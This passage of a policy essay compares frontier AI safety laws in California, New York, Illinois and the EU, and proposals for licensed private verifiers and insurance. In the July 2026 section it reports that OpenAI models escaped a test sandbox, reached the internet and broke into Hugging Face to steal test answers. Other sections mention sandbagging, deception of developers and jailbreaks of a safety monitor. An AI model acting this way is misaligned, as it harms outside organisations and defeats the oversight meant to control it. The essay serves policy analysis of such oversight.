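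The regulator therefore needs to see the data behind the plan, have the technical skill to judge whether the plan fits the data, and be able to check that the firm carries out the plan. If the regulator can't evaluate the planning, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to write plans that minimise their own costs. Even a well-staffed agency can lack the necessary skill. They cite the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which reported in 2002 that the US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant, but most lacked the expertise to evaluate a plan for controlling microbes.

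### What the American laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have trained a model above the compute threshold, or have started to, and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to:

- publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company
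- follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
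- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with the framework, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and in good faith.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. The text sets no minimum for the thresholds or safeguards, and no state body is responsible for approving the framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 18 hours. A company may commit several violations, and it also risks bad publicity and reports from legally protected whistleblowers. But the fine alone is too small to make a large developer accept an expensive delay.

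New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and to report incidents within 72 hours. Repeated violations raise the maximum fine to $3 million. An earlier version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

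The larger difference is that New York creates a permanent office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, and large developers pay for the office. It can write rules and consider requiring more information, including copies of the frameworks. The office also gives the state a place to build expertise. However, the law doesn't expressly allow it to reject a framework for being too weak.

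Illinois adds an outside audit through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers don't need to have a framework or an annual audit until 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation, and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

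Illinois requires a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer did what its framework says. An adequacy assessment would evaluate whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A developer with a weak framework could therefore follow it exactly and receive a clean report. But the law also requires the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so its drafters seem to have expected even a compliance audit to involve more than going through a checklist.

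Congress may override parts of these laws. Soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill with similar duties and twice-yearly audits by licensed private verifiers. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the bill would block, for three years, state laws aimed at AI model development.

### What the EU adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also starts from a framework that the developer writes. But a company that signs the safety chapter commits to state-of-the-art evaluations and to a report on each model that gives the results and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report goes to the European AI Office, whose staff must assess it. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's duties.

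The EU's "state of the art" standard changes as evaluations improve, so a developer that still relies on last year's tests after models have solved them no longer meets it. This lets the EU avoid writing the tests, but its officials have to know which current evaluations are best and whether a developer ran them with enough effort to bring out the model's abilities. In California, the Attorney General can open a case just by comparing a company's conduct with its published safety plan.

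| Regime | What outsiders check | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publication, honesty and compliance with the developer's own framework | Attorney General | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with an office that can ask for more information | New state office and Attorney General | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus internal controls | Private auditor and Attorney General | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
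| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Also whether evaluations and safeguards are good enough | AI Office | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

The Commission can fine a provider and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Some of the requests dealt with the safety of the most advanced models. Others dealt with copyright and transparency, especially those sent to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office or had not published summaries of their training data (TIC's en la Web, 2026, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*).

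The Commission took a harder tone after AI agents broke into outside organisations over the summer. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

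Someone at the Office must have had a view of what a sufficient account would contain to call those documents insufficient. That takes less judgement than deciding whether a model is safe, which was not among the steps reported from August to October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all.

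### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it removes the obstacles to large-scale hacking. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important software vulnerabilities.

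OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes three evaluations for this level. One uses professional-level hacking contests, another measures how consistently the model breaks into web applications, and the third places it in a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 network scenarios, up from eight for its predecessor. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three evaluations.

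OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary for the High level but not sufficient. The simulated networks, for example, lack the defences and monitoring of a well-protected real one. There was also evidence against a High rating, since the model solved none of the longer attack scenarios that Irregular, an outside security company, gave it. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had reached the High level, so it treated the model as High and applied safeguards against misuse by hackers.

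Days later, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out other safeguards that its framework required. These were meant to protect against misalignment, the risk that the model itself might deceive OpenAI, sabotage research or hide its abilities while staff used it. If the group was right, OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

OpenAI replied that it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only when a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had already conceded in the system card that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text did not look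 ambiguous.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust evaluation or settled threshold for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these tests and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world in tests of autonomous work.

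OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that well either. OpenAI can defend the difference, because the model had passed every cyber threshold, while OpenAI read the substitute tests of autonomy as evidence against it. But without a stated threshold for autonomy, an outsider can't tell what result would have changed OpenAI's mind.

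| Question | How to answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI publish a report with the model? | Read the documents | Yes |
| Did OpenAI treat the model as High in cybersecurity? | Read the documents | Yes |
| Was its monitoring of internal use enough to serve as the disputed safeguards? | Mostly read the documents | OpenAI itself called it inadequate for a full report on those safeguards |
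| Did the framework require the safeguards for every High model used internally? | Interpret the wording | Disputed |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Judge substitute tests and expert opinion | Disputed |
| Had the model really reached the High level? | Judge evaluation results | Uncertain, but OpenAI's precaution made an answer unnecessary |

A lawyer could deal with the first four rows. A court that accepted the Midas Project's reading of the framework could find a violation without deciding what the model could do, but if it accepted OpenAI's reading, it would need experts on evaluating autonomous agents. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

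The same system card shows how much a compliance audit can leave out. OpenAI hired people to attack the automatic monitor that blocks dangerous requests. In 1,375 hours they found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably got past the monitor on all the sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when testers could make up to 200 attempts at each.

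OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, mainly because new jailbreaks would be hard to find, attackers would still face detection and bans, and the company expected to fix publicly known jailbreaks quickly. A compliance auditor could confirm that OpenAI did the testing and that its internal Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards. Judging whether the approval was right requires someone who understands what ten hours of expert effort implies about real attackers.

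### The dispute returns in July

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken out of a locked-down test environment. They used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

Critics asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. The company had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, describes two ways to reach it. A model can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended real systems, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

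Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, but he saw room for argument. The first route requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the vulnerabilities used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Anyone could check the definition in the public framework, but applying it took a security expert with access to the technical details of the attack.

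OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level. It promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

The breach also revived the February argument. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. Those days of independent work are strong evidence that OpenAI's later models had long-range autonomy. They don't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had it five months earlier, but the breach shows how little time a developer may have between the first doubtful test result and a real incident.

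OpenAI chooses what goes into its Preparedness Framework, but SB 53 requires the company to follow what it has published. In a July article, Nolan calls the framework a voluntary commitment, but only its contents are voluntary.

California's duty to report incidents may not cover a breach like the Hugging Face one. All but one of the categories in the law's definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation of hacking skill. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI designed that evaluation to bring out deception, but it would take technical experts to judge whether the breach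 showed a materially higher risk.

The European request for information that Virkkunen disclosed in October covers this incident, so the AI Office has at least begun to ask OpenAI about it.

### Can a developer comply by writing a weak plan?

Johnston said in February that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company may adopt any safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A developer could set the threshold for its highest danger level so high that no model would ever trigger the safeguards. The law does not clearly address this.

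The law may even reward vagueness. OpenAI got into difficulty in February because its framework tied particular safeguards to a particular level. Had it promised only "appropriate measures", the Midas Project would have had much less to compare its conduct against. Companies' lawyers will notice this advantage of vague wording when they next revise their frameworks. Coglianese and Lazer saw a similar danger in vague planning rules, which are hard to enforce consistently and give companies more opportunity to win over inspectors.

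Defenders of the approach reply that publishing safety plans pushes companies to improve them. Journalists, customers, employees and rival companies can all read a plan, and a company that weakens its plan must explain why in public. Yearly reviews give companies a regular occasion to make improvements, and a company whose plan is plainly worse than its competitors' may be embarrassed into strengthening it.

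The events of February support part of this reply. A small watchdog group needed only days to find a possible violation in public documents, and OpenAI had to defend itself in the press. Publishing a plan clearly helps outsiders catch departures from it, but there is less reason to think it makes the plan stricter. OpenAI's announced revision would say explicitly that High cyber ability alone does not trigger the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI regards that as a clarification, and its critics could fairly call it a retreat. Either way, the new wording would require the safeguards in fewer cases than the critics believed the old wording did. OpenAI also said it was speeding up its work on monitoring and on measuring autonomy, so its practice may improve even if the text becomes narrower.

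The yearly review doesn't have to make a framework stricter either. SB 53 requires a developer to update its framework "as appropriate", and a company can lower a commitment if it publishes a justification. The law has been in force for less than a year, so there has been little time to see whether revisions strengthen or weaken the frameworks.

Comparing companies' frameworks works best for finding obvious gaps, such as the lack of a plan for internal use. It works less well for thresholds, because each developer defines its own, and a reader needs expertise in biology or hacking to tell which of two definitions is stricter. Two companies could also publish identical thresholds while one tests its models much more rigorously. Comparison can also lead a cautious company to lower its standards when it sees how little its competitors have promised.

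Experience with pollution rules partly supports the defenders. Massachusetts required firms that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but didn't make them follow the plans or publish them. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Many of those projects probably saved money, whereas delaying a frontier model seldom does. In a later study of environmental rules, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash concluded that such strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main approach.

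One remedy is to require every developer to meet a fixed minimum as well as follow its own plan. The Department of Agriculture did this for meat by combining each company's own plan with government limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. For AI, the equivalent would be either a regulator-designed test, which would be hard to keep current, or a moving standard like the EU's, which would need officials who can apply it.

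A legislature could also require more precise plans without setting the level of safety. Each developer would have to name in its framework the evaluations for each threshold, the results that trigger each safeguard, and what it will assume when it has no good test. OpenAI would then have had to state in advance how it would treat a model whose long-range autonomy it could not measure. The Attorney General could have checked OpenAI's conduct against that answer by reading, but would still have needed an expert to judge whether the answer was safe.

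## Can licensed private auditors replace government tests?

An Attorney General who needs an expert to judge whether a developer's plan is safe could use a private one. Several proposals would have the state license private firms, which supporters call independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess AI developers. Each IVO would choose its own tests and replace them when they went out of date. Officials would not have to write any tests, but they would still have to decide whose tests are good enough.

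### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. Weil (2026), a law professor and critic of the idea, sums up the reasoning behind it in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*: agencies understand AI less well than the companies building it, and competition should push private regulators to keep their methods current.

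Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary scheme. A developer could opt in to oversight by a government-authorized private body, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the developer would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when customers misused its models. Ball wanted several such bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers could also choose to have no private oversight, which limits how strict any of these bodies can be.

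Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes private verification, turned the proposal into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which the government sets the standard, a licensed body tests against it, and the developer only builds the system. Not all state bills have kept these roles separate. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have let a private organization accredited by the state Attorney General both set the standards and test against them. Developers that met the standards would have been protected from tort liability. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

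Connecticut went further than any other state, according to Weil. A law enacted in spring 2026 creates a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but would not shield it completely. The department will therefore have to judge whether a verifier's methods for assessing AI are sound. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the approach.

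Critics ask whether these verifiers would do more than check a developer against its own safety framework, as the Illinois compliance audit does. A developer with a weak framework can pass that kind of audit. In *What Should Be Done*, Ball calls the criticism legitimate but expects verifiers who work inside the labs to learn quickly. He thinks that after a few years they might agree on best practices, and perhaps write the standards themselves.

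Fathom promises more from the start. Its Washington Examiner opinion piece about an earlier draft of the federal bill, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, likens verification to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a laboratory kept its word. This would be an adequacy assessment, but it is harder than the comparison suggests, because a crash test measures the forces on a dummy directly, while an AI verifier has to infer from evaluation results what a model might help someone do.

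### How sure can an auditor be?

Either an adequacy assessment or a compliance audit can be superficial, so its value also depends on how much the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. A level expresses how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

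| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; test logs, staff interviews, the model without its safeguards | Careless practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
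| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, training data and relevant decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

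In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level outside assessors had reached. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027, and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027.

The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 matters a great deal for capability evaluations. An AAL-1 auditor might find no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The model could still have that ability, because testing with poor tools can hide what a model can do, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's own evaluations, remove the safeguards and look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. They can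 also check that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

Good tests are expensive compared with these budgets. Having people attempt one set of 50 long tasks could cost as much as a whole AAL-2 audit. A verifier with several clients could spread that cost across them, but one with a single client would probably reuse existing tests or rely on the developer's. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of validating the company's selection. They also want each finding to expire when the model, its safeguards or how people access it changes materially, because some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

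Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that would carry out, promote or insure such audits. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote them, and Fortune (2026) lists Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's funders. The table is still a useful guide to what auditors can learn at each level of access. The dates are less reliable because they come from people who want these audits to happen, and because meeting them depends on investment that nobody had promised.

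### The FRONTIER Act, step by step

H.R. 9925, which Representative Obernolte introduced in July, would require every "large" developer to hire an outside auditor for an annual compliance audit. The auditor would need experience with experts in frontier model safety, but no license. "Very large" developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether their frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only internally.

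In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, licensing and supervision work as follows:

1. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment, including minimum requirements for assessments.
2. An applicant submits a plan. It lists the benchmarks, metrics and methods the applicant will use, its procedure for prescribing fixes, the qualifications of its staff, and how it will keep its methods up to date with the technology.
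3. To grant a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks can advise on this.
4. The IVO assesses the developer continuously and reports at least every six months, sending the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If new information overturns an earlier finding, it has seven days to file a supplement.
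5. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments at any time, for example to reproduce an IVO's findings or to see whether a developer has made the recommended fixes.
6. The Under Secretary must revoke a license on finding that technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. Other grounds include a misleading plan, a loss of independence, and approval of models whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate.

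Fathom rightly praises the bill for not writing a single testing method into law. An IVO could replace a benchmark in a week if its approved plan allowed it. The bill moves test design to private firms, but the government then has to judge every applicant's tests.

Some of those judgments are easy. If frontier models score 99.9% on a benchmark, an official needs no training in AI to see that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. But methods can also become obsolete while scores stay low, such as when newer models recognize the test and underperform on purpose, or when the IVO's software can't bring out their full capabilities. An official who looks only at the scores will mistake the low results for good news. To recognize that the methods are obsolete in such cases, the Under Secretary needs staff or panel members who know how the best evaluators currently work.

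If a second IVO reproduces the first one's result, an official can rule out careless work and some kinds of dishonesty. But both firms can miss the same ability if they use similar tasks and software. Panel members might notice what they missed, but independent members may be hard to find because many frontier AI experts hold shares in the companies, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

The standard that IVOs apply is harder still. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model might materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. If B is the expected yearly benefit, D the damage from a catastrophe and p its yearly probability,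 one natural reading is that a model passes when

p × D < B

Suppose a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and could contribute to a catastrophe costing $2 trillion. It passes if the yearly probability of that catastrophe is below 2.5%. An IVO that puts the probability at 1% would approve the model, and one that puts it at 4% would not. No capability evaluation produces such a probability. An evaluator can find out whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, but must then guess how many people would try to use that help and how many would succeed.

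Besides designing, running and interpreting tests, an IVO would therefore make the first decision about how much risk the public should bear in return for the benefits of AI, which is a political question. The Under Secretary can influence that decision through the minimum requirements and by refusing licenses, but the bill doesn't specify how cautious an IVO should be when the probability is so uncertain.

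A bad report has weak direct consequences. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommended fixes, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send its response to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the assessment. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for not hiring an IVO, denying access, missing these deadlines or misrepresenting the facts. The list of violations does not include failing the assessment or ignoring a recommended fix. However, the Under Secretary's rules must specify when corrective action is mandatory, so the consequences of a bad report depend heavily on those rules.

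The system could also take two years to produce its first report, not counting the time to review applications. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the rules, developers have a year from the first suitable license to retain an IVO, and the first report can take another six months. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months, so a plan approved at the start might need several new sets of tests before the first report arrived.

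### Emergency orders

The bill has a separate procedure for urgent cases. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. With or without a referral, the Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement.

A provisional order can last up to 45 days and is based on a preliminary determination. A final order lasts 90 days, is renewable, and requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making that finding only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods. The section on emergency orders does not require the Secretary to publish any. A government without published methods could therefore keep a model off the market for 135 days, and longer with renewals,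 without applying a technical method to it.

Publishing methods would tell developers what the government considers dangerous, but it would also require the Secretary to apply those methods before each final order. A Secretary who wants more discretion therefore has an incentive to publish nothing. However, a strict requirement for tests could leave the government unable to act on a new danger that no published method covers. A sensible compromise would be to require an assessment by the best available method, published or not, before any final order, since the provisional order gives officials up to 45 days to prepare the assessment.

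If a developer asks for a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it, so officials need someone who can defend an interpretation of evaluation results against the developer's experts. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Ball said nobody knew what the restrictions of June 2026 required. Under the bill, similar restrictions would need a written basis if the government imposed them because of such a risk.

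### The bill, the accord and the state schemes

H.R. 9925 has sponsors from both parties. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on July 23, and had taken no further action by early September. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump on September 29 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

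| Scheme | Who approves the verifier | Duty or reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | State Attorney General | Shield from tort liability | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | State consumer-protection department | Help in court, but no full shield | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Duty for very large developers | Referred to House committees in July 2026 |
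| White House accord | The companies hire their own auditors | Voluntary commitment | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 |

The accord is much faster than the bill, but its auditors are due a month before its standards. Until the standards are ready, an auditor can check a company against the company's own framework or against criteria the auditor chooses. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to approve the verifier's methods before any assessment began.

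### Who chooses the verifier, and who pays?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose its own licensed IVO and typically pay it. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Securities issuers shopped around for the best rating, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. An IVO that hopes for repeat business has the same reason. Competition can therefore push IVOs to make their tests easier, even though it is supposed to improve them.

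Under the bill, IVOs must disclose their funding, and they lose their license if a change compromises their independence from the industry. Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't get the official version softened before the government sees it. Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent the IVOs are. An IVO also loses its license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to record every weakness they find.

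The protections against financial pressure are less complete. The bill prohibits any financial interest between auditor and developer for the yearly compliance audit, and any payment that depends on the result, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. Brundage and colleagues say a ban on payment by result would not be enough, because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable finding. They note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees.

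Verifiers would struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few frontier AI companies. If one verifier served all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees, each signatory would provide about 17% of its revenue. If three verifiers divided the six equally, each client would provide half. More competition among verifiers therefore makes each one more dependent on its clients, unless it earns most of its income elsewhere.

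The simplest remedy would be to stop developers from choosing their own IVO. The government could assign one to each company, change the assignment every few years, and pay for the work with a levy on the industry. New York is already set to charge large developers for its new AI office. Brundage and colleagues require payment to come from a source other than the audited company at AAL-3 and above, and they wanted progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026.

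Another possibility is a single industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one, following a July essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers, as a model. With only one verifier, a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient one. But if companies governed the body together, they could agree to keep its tests easy.

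Officials would also have to decide what counts as independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some existing evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act requires independence from the AI industry and does not mention ideology. But officials would have a lot of discretion in deciding whether "every element" of a plan is adequate, and a hostile official could use it to exclude a competent critic of the industry.

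Victims of an IVO's mistake could rarely sue it. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims for losses that arise when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materializes. The only exception is death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Under the bill's definition, an IVO that followed the law and the Under Secretary's rules cannot have committed willful misconduct. If a cyberattack cost $5 billion but injured nobody, the victims could not sue the IVO even if it had lied in its report. They could still sue the developer, which gets no such immunity.

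Without some protection from liability, few firms would apply for a license. A firm paid $1 million for an assessment could not accept even a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $1 billion, because the expected cost would equal its whole fee. But the bill protects verifiers from far more than ruinous claims. It could have capped an IVO's liability at a multiple of its fee, so that the firm could still lose money through careless work. As drafted, the main penalty for a bad assessment is the loss of a license, which again depends on whether the Under Secretary can recognize a bad assessment.

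Weil objects to the whole model because a government with enough expertise to police a market of verifiers would have much less reason to outsource the work. Weil is right that officials need expertise, but overlooks that judging a test takes much less work than building one. A few specialists could have reviewed the design of ARC-AGI-3 in weeks, without their own game studio. A small expert office could probably supervise several IVOs whose combined work it could never do itself. Without experts, the office would have to choose which IVOs to license by how convincing their applications were.

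### Would an insurer judge better?

Weil would replace the paid verifier with an insurer. The government would require each frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Before selling a policy, the insurer would assess the developer, perhaps by hiring the same specialists an IVO would use. It would keep monitoring the company during the year and could require safety improvements as a condition of coverage. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment. The insurer would have a reason to judge risk accurately, since it would have to pay claims if it were too lenient and would lose the client if it were too strict.

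Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products, as a precedent for private auditing. Fire-insurance companies backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when faulty electrical equipment burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for the testing, and Weil thinks this still works because the people a product might hurt are usually its buyers. Much of the risk from frontier AI, however, falls on people who never chose to use the model.

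The scheme needs strong liability law. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on that report, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer pays what its client owes, so if a developer owes its victims nothing, the insurer has no reason to care how dangerous the model is. Tort protection of the kind in SB 813 would therefore undermine mandatory insurance.

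In Weil's view, officials could set the minimum amount of insurance and check that insurers are solvent and follow ordinary rules of conduct, without needing to know which models are safe. Insurers would assess a model's capability evaluations, its training compute and how widely people use it. They would charge more where the evidence is unclear, which would give developers a financial reason to make their models easier to evaluate.

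How well this works depends on the size of the possible harm. The lowest premium that covers an insurer's expected claims is about

premium = p × (D or C, whichever is smaller)

where p is the yearly probability of an event, D the damage and C the most the policy pays out. The insurer then adds its costs, a profit and a margin for uncertainty. The examples below assume a policy that pays up to $10 billion. The probabilities are invented, and the damage in the last row is the $16 trillion that Weil gives as the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

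| Event | Yearly probability | Damage | Expected harm per year | Expected insurance payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into a company | 20% | $50 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| A large cyberattack | 1% | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| A pandemic started with a model's help | 0.1% | $16 trillion | $16 billion | $10 million |

The insurer's interest matches the public's for the first two events, but society's expected loss from the third is 1,600 times the insurer's. The insurer has no more reason to pay for a good biology evaluation than to prevent ordinary break-ins, although the expected harm is far greater. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect such extreme risks and would keep public oversight for them. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones. An official would therefore still have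 to judge evaluations for the dangers that led governments to consider testing AI models.

Weil points out that many of the same precautions reduce both kinds of risk. Better containment during tests would have helped prevent the Hugging Face breach and would also help against a model that tried to escape human control. These precautions work less well against biological weapons, because a developer with excellent network security can still sell a model that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

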